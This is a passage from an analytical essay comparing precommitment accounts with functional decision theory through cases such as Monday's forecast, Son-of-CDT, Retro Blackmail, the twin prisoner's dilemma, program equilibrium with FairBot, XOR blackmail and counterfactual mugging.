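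Schmied could reply that the standing commitment adapts. If the agent knows that she will meet both predictors, it would have been good to be committed to taking both boxes, so she has committed herself to that. FDT leads to the same choice, since both forecasts depend on what her procedure returns in the original problem. The third step of the argument still holds in this case, but only because it does not specify what she will do.

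A harder case is a demon who gives a million dollars to everyone who has never made a standing commitment. An agent who has made one does not get the million, whatever the commitment covers. Making the commitment is an act with its own consequences, and an act cannot be good by definition if somebody might punish people for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such cases are unfair. They discuss a case nearly the same as the Revenge, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They grant that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes people for using it, or who punishes them in one problem for behaving rationally in another. Their claim for FDT covers only fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. By this test, Newcomb's problem is fair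 and the Revenge is unfair.

Schwarz finds the two cases completely analogous, because in each the demon effectively gives a million to anyone she believes has a certain disposition. But he overlooks that in Newcomb's problem the agent acts on the disposition that earns the million, whereas in the Revenge that disposition concerns a choice she isn't facing. A causal decision theorist will still say that the agent's present behaviour doesn't affect whether she gets the million in either case, because the demon has already acted. Only someone who already thinks that an accurate forecast depends on the choice it forecasts will find Newcomb's problem fairer than the Revenge.

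Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, but other agents may win. The game seems to treat the FDT agent unfairly, although the punishment depends only on what each agent does.

Fairness matters for comparing decision theories, but an agent choosing a commitment loses as much to an unfair demon as to a fair one. For her, the better reply is that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare, which is a plausible empirical claim but could be false.

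A reader of Schmied's post raised a different difficulty. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The reader asked whether they had just committed to always demanding $9. That commitment earns $9 if the other player prefers $1 to nothing. If the other player has already committed to rejecting anything below $5, it earns nothing, and a commitment to demanding $5 would have been better. Both players might have made the standing commitment, and its wording doesn't specify which of them should give way.

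### Monday's forecast and Tuesday's commitment

Even an agent who expects to meet only ordinary Newcomb predictors may commit herself too late. Suppose the events run as follows:

- **Monday:** The predictor studies the agent, forecasts what she will do on Wednesday, and either fills box B or leaves it empty.
- **Tuesday:** The agent hears about the boxes for the first time. Someone offers her a free device that will force her to take one box.
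- **Wednesday:** She faces the boxes and can't see into box B.

Let *p* be her probability on Tuesday that box B is full. If she follows CDT, she takes *p* to be the same whether or not she accepts the device. She expects *p* × $1,000,000 with the device and *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 without it, because without it she will take both boxes. She therefore turns the device down, and she would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone from installing it. On Sunday, she would have valued it at $979,000. A standing commitment that covers these boxes would have the same effect as the device, so she has the same reason to refuse the commitment on Tuesday.

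An FDT agent takes one box on Wednesday whether or not she has the device. Monday's forecast depends on her decision procedure, so she still values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

An EDT agent who hasn't looked in the box would also be willing to commit on Tuesday. Committing to one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it on Monday, so she gets the same two figures as the FDT agent. She would refuse only after looking, when committing would no longer give her evidence about what is in the box. Schmied thinks the great commitment works well with EDT. Monday's forecast is therefore a problem for people who judge commitments by their effects. But precommitment looked like a replacement for FDT largely because ordinary causation was enough to explain why it helps.

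### The successor that causal decision theory would choose

A CDT agent who could adopt any decision rule on Tuesday, and be sure of following it from then on, would not choose FDT. Suppose she expects two Newcomb problems. One predictor made her forecast on Monday, and another will make hers on Thursday. Each is right 99% of the time. Writing *M* for *p* × $1,000,000, the value of the million that may already be in Monday's box, the possible rules compare as follows:

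| Boxes forecast on Monday | Boxes forecast on Thursday | Value by CDT on Tuesday | Value by FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | *M* + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | *M* + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | *M* + $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | *M* + $12,000 | $22,000 |

By CDT's standard, the best rule is to take both boxes if the prediction has already been made and one box if it has not. By that standard, taking one box in both problems is $1,000 worse. If Monday's predictor foresaw which rule the agent would adopt, Monday's box is probably empty. An agent following CDT's best rule can then expect about $1,001,000 from the two problems together, while an FDT agent can expect $1,980,000.

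*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives the general result. If an agent follows CDT at time *t* and can rewrite her own decision procedure, CDT recommends a new procedure, called "Son-of-CDT", that always performs the act that would have been best given the causal relations at *t*. She will then do well in every predictor problem that begins after *t* and badly in every one that began earlier.

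Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the change with a CDT agent who will have to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent expects 2 if she alters herself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the alteration, and 1 if she doesn't. If she gets the same opportunity only after the copying, she turns it down, because altering herself no longer alters the copy. She wants the highest payoff for herself at both times, and only what she can affect has changed.

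The date of a prediction is only a rough guide to whether a commitment can affect it. A commitment made on Tuesday can't affect a forecast made on Thursday if the predictor uses only notes she took on Monday. Soares and Fallenstein use this point in a case called Retro Blackmail. A rich computer system trades shares, and a researcher has a copy of its original code. She can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

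A system that follows CDT won't rewrite itself to refuse payment, even though doing so before the researcher decides looks like an early commitment. She decides by working out what the original code would lead to, and the system reasons that it can't affect her answer now. If the original code would lead to a refusal, she won't release the virus, whatever the system does. If it would lead to payment, she will release the virus, and then paying loses $100 million while refusing loses $150 million. If the system were certain that she expected payment, it would even spend $49 million to prevent the rewriting.

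Soares and Fallenstein prefer a system that expects the researcher's copy of its code to reach the same conclusion it does about whether to rewrite itself. Such a system would rewrite itself, and the researcher would foresee this and make no threat. They add that an updateless version of CDT still pays. Ignoring the fact that it has seen the virus doesn't help a system that thinks it can't influence the researcher's copy.

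Acting sooner wouldn't have helped the system either, because its original code existed before it could do anything. Nor would it help a person if the predictor made the forecast before she was born, as in Meacham's example.

### Refusing on Tuesday what one wanted on Sunday

Yudkowsky and Soares count this result against CDT. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent wants to abandon CDT for future problems and keep it for those already under way. They credit the point to Frank Arntzenius and to Soares and Fallenstein. They report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who defend CDT, accept the result and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational.

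This position is less strange than it sounds. On Sunday, the device would have brought the agent a million dollars, and on Tuesday it would only cost her $1,000. She can want it on Sunday and refuse it on Tuesday without changing her aims or getting the facts wrong, just as someone might buy fire insurance before a fire but not after it. A supporter of FDT will reply that the comparison is poor, because a fire doesn't depend on how she reasons about insurance, whereas Monday's forecast is accurate because it reflects how she decides. The two sides are then back to disagreeing about whether that kind of dependence should count.

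Meacham makes the demand for self-endorsement more exact. Given particular beliefs and values, a decision rule recommends itself if the whole-life strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. He doesn't count it against a rule if it fails this test when the agent expects to forget things, change her values or stray from the rule. Even without these excuses, EDT fails the test with transparent boxes and CDT fails it with Satan's Apple, unless the agents can bind themselves. In the example of Monday's forecast, whether CDT passes depends on the day, because it ranks taking one box highest given the agent's beliefs on Sunday and taking both highest given her beliefs on Tuesday.

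Other tests of consistency favour CDT. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that standard EDT, unlike standard CDT, violates a principle of this kind. The agent who takes both boxes on Wednesday may wish she had heard about the device on Sunday, but by CDT's standard she has no reason to regret taking the second box.

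Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They find it absurd that parents might have to hide textbooks on the correct decision theory for their children's good. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be good news, but judging a choice by how good the news of it would be is EDT's method. Under CDT, whether the parents should raise her to take one box depends on whether the predictor has already studied her.

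### Whether such early predictions exist

Schmied acknowledges the Son-of-CDT problem but replies that people face almost none of it in practice. He argues that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. The predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and he finds this hard to imagine because the two are so similar. He thinks the same is probably true of almost every agent in the universe that comes to see the point of the commitment. At first he allowed one exception for humans, cooperation with distant beings who reason similarly. A reader persuaded him that this case only requires the right view of what varies with the agent's choice, and he concluded that humans don't have the problem at all.

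This reply sets a higher standard of accuracy than it needs to. A predictor only has to forecast which boxes the agent will take, not identify the agent's decision theory, and her forecasts don't have to be very accurate. Suppose an old school friend makes the forecast and is right 60% of the time. If her success comes entirely from understanding how the agent makes decisions, then under FDT taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. People do judge old friends partly by impressions they formed long ago, for example when deciding whether to lend them money.

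But the friend probably relies on the agent's habits. Suppose the agent reads Schmied's argument in middle age and changes how she makes decisions. The friend's early impressions of her would have been the same if she had found the argument unconvincing. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on her new way of deciding, and an FDT agent would take both boxes, just as she would if the forecast were based on eye colour. The two accounts disagree only if someone made the forecast early and also foresaw how the agent's thinking would change. Ordinary acquaintances can rarely do that, so Schmied's reply is reasonable as far as people are concerned.

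Schmied's reply is less convincing for almost every agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with access to an agent's original code can place the agent in a problem that began in its past. A perfect predictor with the code can foresee everything that follows from it, including the agent's later changes of mind. In Retro Blackmail, a system that follows Son-of-CDT loses $100 million, while one that follows FDT loses nothing. Even where Schmied's reply succeeds, it depends on a fact about who has been predicting whom, so the step from the standing commitment to FDT's choices isn't true by definition either.

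### What the commitment covers and why an agent would make it

The phrase "whatever it would have been good to be committed to" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it covers only what a commitment can still affect once the agent makes it. A CDT agent has good reason to adopt this narrow commitment on Tuesday if nobody penalises her for doing so. She will still take both boxes on Wednesday, so she hasn't become an FDT agent.

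On the broad reading, the phrase covers any commitment that would have been good to have before the forecast, however long ago the forecast was made. An agent who adopts the broad version on Tuesday takes one box on Wednesday, as FDT recommends, because a commitment to one box would have been worth $979,000 on Sunday. But on Tuesday a CDT agent would do $1,000 better with a version that makes an exception for Monday's boxes, so by CDT she should not adopt the broad one. Schmied's third step is plausible for a causal decision theorist only on the narrow reading, but his fourth step is true only on the broad one.

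A CDT agent could still have practical reasons to accept the broad version. Suppose she thinks she has a one-in-a-million chance of ever facing a forecast like Monday's. The right to make an exception for it is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. She might give that up for a rule that is easier to remember, or to reassure people who suspect she will claim an exception whenever it suits her. The rarer such forecasts are, the less she gives up by promising to honour them, so Schmied's claim that they hardly exist helps him more here than as a defence of the definition. The computer system in Retro Blackmail would not make the promise, because the exception may be worth $50 million to it.

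An agent who accepts the broad version for these reasons will act like an FDT agent without agreeing with FDT. She adopted the rule because it was convenient, and it happens to cover a case she never expected to meet. If she does meet it, she will know that the predictor made its prediction before she adopted the rule, and that following the rule will cost her $1,000.

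## Copies and agents who reason alike

A predictor bases its forecast on something about the agent, so the agent can at least imagine committing early enough to influence that forecast. But a twin who reasons exactly as the agent does may never have heard of the agent. FDT treats the twin's choice much as it treats an accurate forecast, whereas a precommitment works through its effects and may have no effect on the twin.

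### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
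| Agent defects | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A CDT agent again reasons that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks which choice their shared reasoning should lead to. If it leads them to cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if it leads them to defect, each gets $1,000, so she cooperates.

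Choosing a policy doesn't change the CDT agent's answer. She learns nothing before she chooses, so her only policies are "cooperate" and "defect", and fixing her own policy doesn't change the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of imagining a change in a program's policy. The source code could compile differently only on the agent's own machine, or it could compile differently wherever it is run, including on the twin's machine. Updateless CDT imagines the first change and defects, while FDT imagines the second and cooperates.

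Soares and Fallenstein accept that a programmer who can edit just one of the two copies, after the copying, should make it defect, because that copy then earns $1,000 more whatever the other does. But a programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Under CDT, a deliberating agent chooses as if she were editing one copy, and under FDT she chooses as if she were writing the code for both.

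CDT's verdict also depends on the agent caring only about her own money. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and makes the twin $1,000,000 richer, whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent who values the twin's money at more than a thousandth of her own will cooperate. Neal, who defends defection in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, acknowledges that the usual assumptions exclude most people's actual motives. He also thinks CDT supports taking one box when Newcomb's predictor is nearly perfect, because only a simulation of the agent's thoughts could be that accurate, and she might be the simulation. That argument doesn't apply to the twins, because even if the agent doesn't know which twin she is, defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way.

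### Commitments that reach the twin

As in Soares and Fallenstein's earlier example, a CDT agent who knows that someone is about to copy her should first commit to cooperating, because the copy inherits the commitment. With these payoffs, the commitment is worth $999,000 to her.

An early commitment can even do better than FDT's own formula. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which someone clones a deterministic agent and then randomly makes one clone a guard and the other an inmate. Each clone learns its own role before choosing. The inmate's payoff comes first:

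| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Before the cloning, the agent has an even chance of ending up in either role. A commitment to cooperate in both roles is worth 3.5 to her on average. Cooperating in only one role is worth 0.5, and defecting in both is worth −0.5. She therefore commits to cooperating in both.

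An agent who follows equation (4), the formula for FDT given earlier, considers different outputs only for the observation she has actually made. A function can give one answer to guards and another to inmates, so when the guard considers changing her output, she holds the inmate's fixed. Each then gains by defecting, and they average −0.5. The post first presented this as a flaw in FDT itself, but a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. That version avoids the problem because one policy covers both roles. The game is one of the rare problems with several agents in which Yudkowsky and Soares expected the two versions to differ.

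An agent who missed the chance to commit before the copying can still influence a twin who sees what she commits to. She should bind herself to cooperate if and only if the twin does. A twin who follows CDT will then cooperate, because cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000. If she instead bound herself to cooperate unconditionally, the twin would defect and take $1,001,000, and she would get nothing.

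*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that programs can make this kind of commitment simultaneously if they can read each other's source code. The simplest design, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects against a program that differs only in formatting. The more flexible FairBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

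Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. By a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, a proof of S exists and both programs find it, provided the maximum length is large enough.

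A CDT agent can have reason to use FairBot without treating her choice as evidence about the twin's. Suppose each twin commits to a program that will play on her behalf. Compared with a program that always defects, FairBot earns $999,000 more against another FairBot, which cooperates because it can read FairBot's code. It earns the same against a program that always defects and $1,000 less against one that always cooperates. If these are the only programs the twin might submit, FairBot is the better choice as long as the twin is at least about a thousandth as likely to submit FairBot as to submit the program that always cooperates.

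### Commitments that don't reach the twin

After the copying, if neither twin can see what the other does, a CDT agent rejects the same commitment because its only effect would be to cost her $1,000. An FDT agent still values cooperating at $999,000 more than defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein's result about Son-of-CDT, the successor that a CDT agent would design for herself, applies here too. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor acts as if it controls the things that are logically correlated with its choices, but only those that are also effects of its own creation. The moment of its creation therefore has what Arbital calls "magical significance", and any agents it builds will treat the same moment as special. Suppose someone copies the original CDT agent on Monday, and on Tuesday each copy builds a successor without seeing what the other is doing. The two successors are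 identical, but they defect against each other, and so do all their descendants, even after centuries of redesign.

In that example, an earlier commitment would at least have helped because the two lines had a common ancestor, but some twins have none. Engineers on opposite sides of the universe might write the same program, just as they might build calculators that give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Each program could commit itself as soon as it started running and still not influence the other. An agent who could choose her own genes could have changed a forecast based on her DNA, but she still couldn't influence a twin like this. FDT recommends cooperating with such a twin because both compute the same function, and no causal precommitment can reproduce that advice.

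### What to judge from and what varies

Such cases are the reason for Schmied's concession that a committed agent still needs the correct counterfactuals. He separates two questions:

- **Which beliefs should the agent judge from?** She can use her present beliefs or those she held before some observation. Schmied calls this the "commitment theory dimension".
- **What varies with her choice?** She can count only its effects, everything it is evidence for, or everything that depends logically on her procedure. Schmied calls this the "decision theory dimension".

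The cases already described show that which beliefs an agent judges from is a separate question from what she thinks will vary with her choice. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent's choice depends on whether she judges from her earlier or her present beliefs. With the twins, nobody observes anything before choosing, so earlier and present beliefs are the same, and the answer depends entirely on what the agent thinks will vary with her choice. MacDermott and colleagues add that updatelessness makes no difference between twins in any game where each player chooses once and has observed nothing.

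When a reader praised Schmied's account for making sense of negotiating with similar agents, he replied that ordinary EDT can handle them without the commitment, which matters for dealing with one's own past and future selves. The advice "do what you would have bound yourself to do" is therefore incomplete. If the agent judges the imagined commitment by its physical effects, she defects against a twin she can't reach. If she judges it by what depends logically on her procedure, she cooperates, but she is then using FDT's graph and faces its problems with impossible suppositions. The remaining option is to judge the commitment as evidence, which Schmied thinks "just works".

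### Precommitment judged as evidence

An updateless EDT agent uses her earlier beliefs to estimate how well things go given that she follows each rule. In the notation used earlier, she picks the rule *r* that maximises E(*V* | Rule = *r*). This formula has no "do" operator. She doesn't imagine intervening, so she needs neither a causal graph nor a logical one.

Suppose the twins' rules match with probability *q*, whichever rule the agent follows. The expected payoffs are then the same as with a Newcomb predictor who is right with probability *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 0.5005. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches one's choice 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent yields $900,000 on average, and defecting yields $101,000.

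An EDT agent who gets the chance to bind herself after the copying takes it, because binding herself is strong evidence that her twin is doing the same. This holds regardless of when the twins diverged or whether they were ever connected.

She does have to know that the twins are alike, which she could learn by watching similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that could learn about such similarities over time. The agent considers hypotheses about its surroundings, including some in which another agent's policy shares parts with its own. What it learns about its own policy then also changes what it expects of the other agent.

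However, the precommitment account loses its appeal to causal decision theorists when it replaces FDT this way. To accept updateless EDT, they would have to count good news about an agent they can't affect as a reason for acting, which is what they originally objected to in EDT.

### XOR blackmail

Looking back to earlier beliefs can remove one drawback of evidential reasoning. The termite letter described earlier is a version of a case by Soares and Fallenstein about an AI system that trades shares. The system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force a chief executive to resign and cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the system asks it for $100 million. As with the termite letter, she sends her message only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

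*XOR blackmail* is named after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". The message explains the whole arrangement without saying which condition holds.

A system that follows ordinary EDT pays when the message comes, because it then loses $100 million instead of $150 million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a standard defence of EDT doesn't help in this case. According to that defence, an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from her act, so she won't choose an act merely for the news it brings. But here even an agent with perfect self-knowledge pays.

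An updateless EDT system compares the two rules by the beliefs it had before the message. If its rule is to pay, the message comes whenever there is no scandal. If its rule is to refuse, the message comes only when there is one. The expected losses are:

- Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The system refuses to pay, which saves it $99.6 million on average. By its earlier beliefs, the scandal has a 0.4% chance of being real whether its rule is to pay or to refuse. The rule is evidence only about whether the message will come and whether the system will lose $100 million by paying. If the message arrives, the system can infer that the scandal is real, and it still refuses.

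CDT and FDT agents also refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent says the message would still have come and she would have lost the payment as well, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent nothing. An updateless EDT agent can refuse without answering this question, because she only compares how well agents with each rule can expect to do.

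### Merely statistical correlations

The twin and blackmail cases support MacDermott and colleagues' judgement that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". A harder test is a correlation that doesn't come from anyone computing or predicting the agent's procedure. FDT agents ignore such correlations, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "merely statistical", but EDT agents may take them into account.

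In Yudkowsky and Soares's *cosmic ray problem*, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she learns that she was hit, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent is practically certain that she takes the $1 unless a ray hits her. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that she had been hit and would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because whether a ray hits them doesn't depend on which amount they choose.

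The EDT agent makes this mistake only if she is almost certain she will take the $1. If the chance of a hit is one in a million, she must think there is less than about a nine-in-a-million chance that she would freely choose the $100. If she thinks the chance is higher, the ray is no longer a likely enough explanation for taking the $100 to deter her.

Updateless EDT avoids the trap altogether. In the problem as stated, the ray changes what the agent does but not the rule she follows, so her rule is no evidence of a hit. With a one-in-a-million chance of a hit, the two rules are worth:

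- Take $100: 0.999999 × $100 + 0.000001 × ($1 − $1,000) ≈ $99.999
- Take $1: 0.999999 × $1 + 0.000001 × ($100 − $1,000) ≈ $0.999

But the problem returns if the ray strikes earlier and changes the rule itself. Suppose the agent is practically certain that she follows the rule "take $1" unless a ray has altered it. Following the rule "take $100" would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, which gives that rule an expected value of about −$900, so under updateless EDT she takes the $1. An FDT agent still takes the $100. The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty if the lesion influences which rule people follow. Updateless EDT therefore protects an agent from misleading correlations with her acts but not with her rules.

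Soares and Fallenstein describe a related problem for EDT in general. An accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives zero probability to every act she won't perform, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Making the agent artificially uncertain about what she will do avoids this, but may introduce irrelevant correlations like the one with the ray. An updateless EDT agent has the same problem with rules she is certain she doesn't follow. FDT can consider those rules, but it has to suppose something impossible to do so.

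FDT and updateless EDT can also disagree in cases that may seem more practical, where people's choices are correlated. Suppose two strangers grew up in the same town, where past pairs have made the same choice 90% of the time because of how the local schools taught them to treat others. The strangers reason quite differently, so an FDT agent defects. An updateless EDT agent might cooperate, since the record suggests she would get $900,000 on average by cooperating and $101,000 by defecting. But if she already knows how her schooling has inclined her, she may learn nothing more about the other person from her choice, and then she defects too. The two theories disagree only if she can't detect that inclination. The smoking lesion seems contrived because it requires the same kind of ignorance about oneself, so MacDermott and colleagues have some reason not to worry about these cases.

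FDT may have the opposite fault of ignoring correlations that matter. Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, considers two agents who both try to follow FDT but have different amounts of computing power and take different shortcuts, so strictly speaking they compute different functions. When one supposes that her own function returns "cooperate", she holds the other's output fixed, so she defects, and so does the other. Their choices are still strongly correlated because both approximate the same ideal. Agents who approximate updateless EDT can use that correlation to cooperate. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that FDT agents cooperate with a twin who runs a "close approximation" of their algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation there of why an approximation is enough.

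A commenter replied that this takes the graph too literally. In the commenter's view, the variables for functions are practical tools for modelling what happens when an agent decides, so the agent may use one variable for two nearly identical programs. That would restore cooperation, but FDT has no rule for when two programs are similar enough to share a variable. Updateless EDT doesn't need such a rule, because it allows for degrees of similarity.

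Kollin doesn't claim that updateless EDT is always better. An agent with too little computing power might overlook the correlation, and in Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion, people usually think the causal version of updateless reasoning gets the right answer. Kollin also denies that any neutral measure of success for decision theories exists, and assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with similar opponents.

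### One strategy for all agents

Meacham suggests another way to deal with other agents in a footnote to his discussion of cohesive decision theory. Since his theory coordinates one person's acts at different times, he proposes coordinating different people's acts in the same way. A *global comprehensive strategy* assigns a whole-life strategy to every possible agent. The deciding agent finds the global strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her. Its value is:

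GCoEU(*GCS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*oupᵢ*) × Σⱼ *oupᵢ*(*wⱼ* : *GCS*) × *u*(*wⱼ*)

- *GCS* is the supposition that everyone acts in accordance with the global strategy.
- *oupᵢ* is one candidate for the objectively correct probabilities to hold before having any evidence, and *cr*(*oupᵢ*) is the deciding agent's credence that it is the right one.
- *wⱼ* is one complete way the world might be, and *u*(*wⱼ*) is its utility to the deciding agent.

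As in cohesive decision theory, the colon can be read as either causal or evidential supposition. Meacham uses objectively correct probabilities so that he doesn't have to choose one agent's starting beliefs to represent everyone's.

The proposal can lead twins who arose independently to defect against each other, although it looks well suited to them because it evaluates both of their strategies together and neither has to influence the other. The problem is that it uses only the deciding agent's utilities. If she cares only about her own money, her best global strategy is for the twin to cooperate while she defects, which would earn her $1,001,000. The twin's best global strategy is the reverse, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

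There are two ways to repair this. The agents could rank global strategies by everyone's interests, but then they would no longer be selfish, and CDT agents with the same concern for each other would already cooperate. Or the theory could assign the same strategy to all agents who reason alike, perhaps by counting exact copies as a single agent. That would make the selfish twins cooperate. But for agents who are similar but not identical, Meacham would need a way to tell which of them are alike enough, and FDT lacks one too.

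## Coin tosses already seen and the choice of starting beliefs

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent who pays her driver is alive because she is someone who pays, and in Newcomb's problem, the agent who leaves the $1,000 has a million in the other box. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent who pays knows she will get nothing in return. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid $100 on tails, and gives her $10,000 if so. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. The coin has landed tails, and she will never meet the predictor again.

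Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

Paying is the better policy when the predictor forecasts the agent's answer correctly with a probability *q* above 0.505.

Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all branches even if the universe constantly splits into parallel ones. The agent therefore can't assume that another version of itself is collecting the $10,000 elsewhere.

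A commenter on Nesov's post gave an everyday comparison. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you would owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that, unlike the predictor, Bob is someone you will see again and want to keep doing you favours.

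### Three versions of the offer

What each account recommends depends on when the agent hears of the offer and on what the predictor uses as a coin.

| | Actual binding | Hypothetical precommitment | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears of the offer before the toss | Bind herself to pay | Pay | Pay |
| She hears of it after the coin lands tails | Refuse, unless an earlier commitment covers it | Pay | Pay |
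| The "coin" is an arithmetical fact that she has since learned | Refuse, unless she bound herself before learning it | Depends on the starting beliefs | Depends on the starting beliefs |

Nesov suggests that if she hears of the offer in time, she sign a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to pay the predictor. On tails she will then hand over $100 to avoid losing $1,000. The contract influences what the predictor foresees, so its expected value is $4,950 under both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent would pay the $100 without a contract.

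Merely resolving to pay is less reliable here than it was for the hitchhiker, whose promise passes Gauthier's test because it saved her life. If the coin lands tails, the mugged agent is $100 worse off than if she had never committed herself, so by that test she should refuse. Both she and the predictor can foresee this before the toss.

In Nesov's own version, the agent hears of the offer only after the coin has landed, when signing a contract would just cost her $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under both CDT and EDT. CDT gives her no reason to pay because paying can't affect what happens on heads, and EDT gives her none because she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence of a gain. A standing commitment adopted before the toss would make her pay, and it would have influenced the predictor in time.

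Under cohesive decision theory, she should pay even if she never committed to anything, because her initial beliefs gave heads and tails equal weight. The causal version gives this result only if her strategy could have influenced the predictor. An FDT agent who uses equation (4) also pays. She supposes that her procedure returns "pay" when the predictor asks for money, and she gives equal weight to tails, where she loses $100, and heads, where the predictor's model of her also returns "pay" and she receives $10,000.

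In the third version, the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin and counts an even digit as tails. The digit is even and could never have been odd. While the agent doesn't know this, binding herself is worth $4,950 to her, as with a coin, although in fact it can only cost her $100. Once she learns the digit, she has no reason to bind herself.

To use hypothetical precommitment, she needs earlier beliefs that allowed for the digit of π being odd. Her own beliefs from last week may be enough. But in cohesive decision theory, an agent's beliefs are probabilities over ways the world could be, and π is usually understood to have the same digits in all of them. An agent whose initial beliefs meet that standard was certain of the digit from the start. Given those beliefs, the policy of paying was always worth −$100, so she should refuse.

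The predictor also faces a problem if the agent can calculate digits of π. Had the digit been odd, the predictor would have had to forecast how the agent would respond if it were even. But an agent who checked would find that it was odd, unless the predictor also imagined the agent's calculation giving a different result, which is another counterpossible.

### Whether commitment theory does better than FDT

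Schmied believes commitment theory is slightly better than "naive TDT-style FDT" (TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal). He cites counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. An agent who updates on seeing tails stops giving weight to heads, which was never really possible, while an agent who acts as she would have committed herself to act still gives it weight.

The criticism is fair for a version of FDT that updates on what the agent sees, but it doesn't apply to equation (4), which leaves the observation out of the probabilities. If the agent's probabilities, *P*, give an even and an odd digit equal weight, paying is worth $4,950 and she pays, whether or not an odd digit was possible.

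However, Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that *P* must leave out so much. They expect an agent's model of the world to include arithmetic, with a variable for 6288 + 1048 that has most of its probability on 7336. They also allow her to have updated the model on everything she has observed so far. If *P* already includes the digit, she should refuse according to equation (4). She should also refuse under commitment theory if she judges the commitment by those beliefs. The advantage Schmied describes therefore comes from using earlier beliefs, which an FDT agent can also use.

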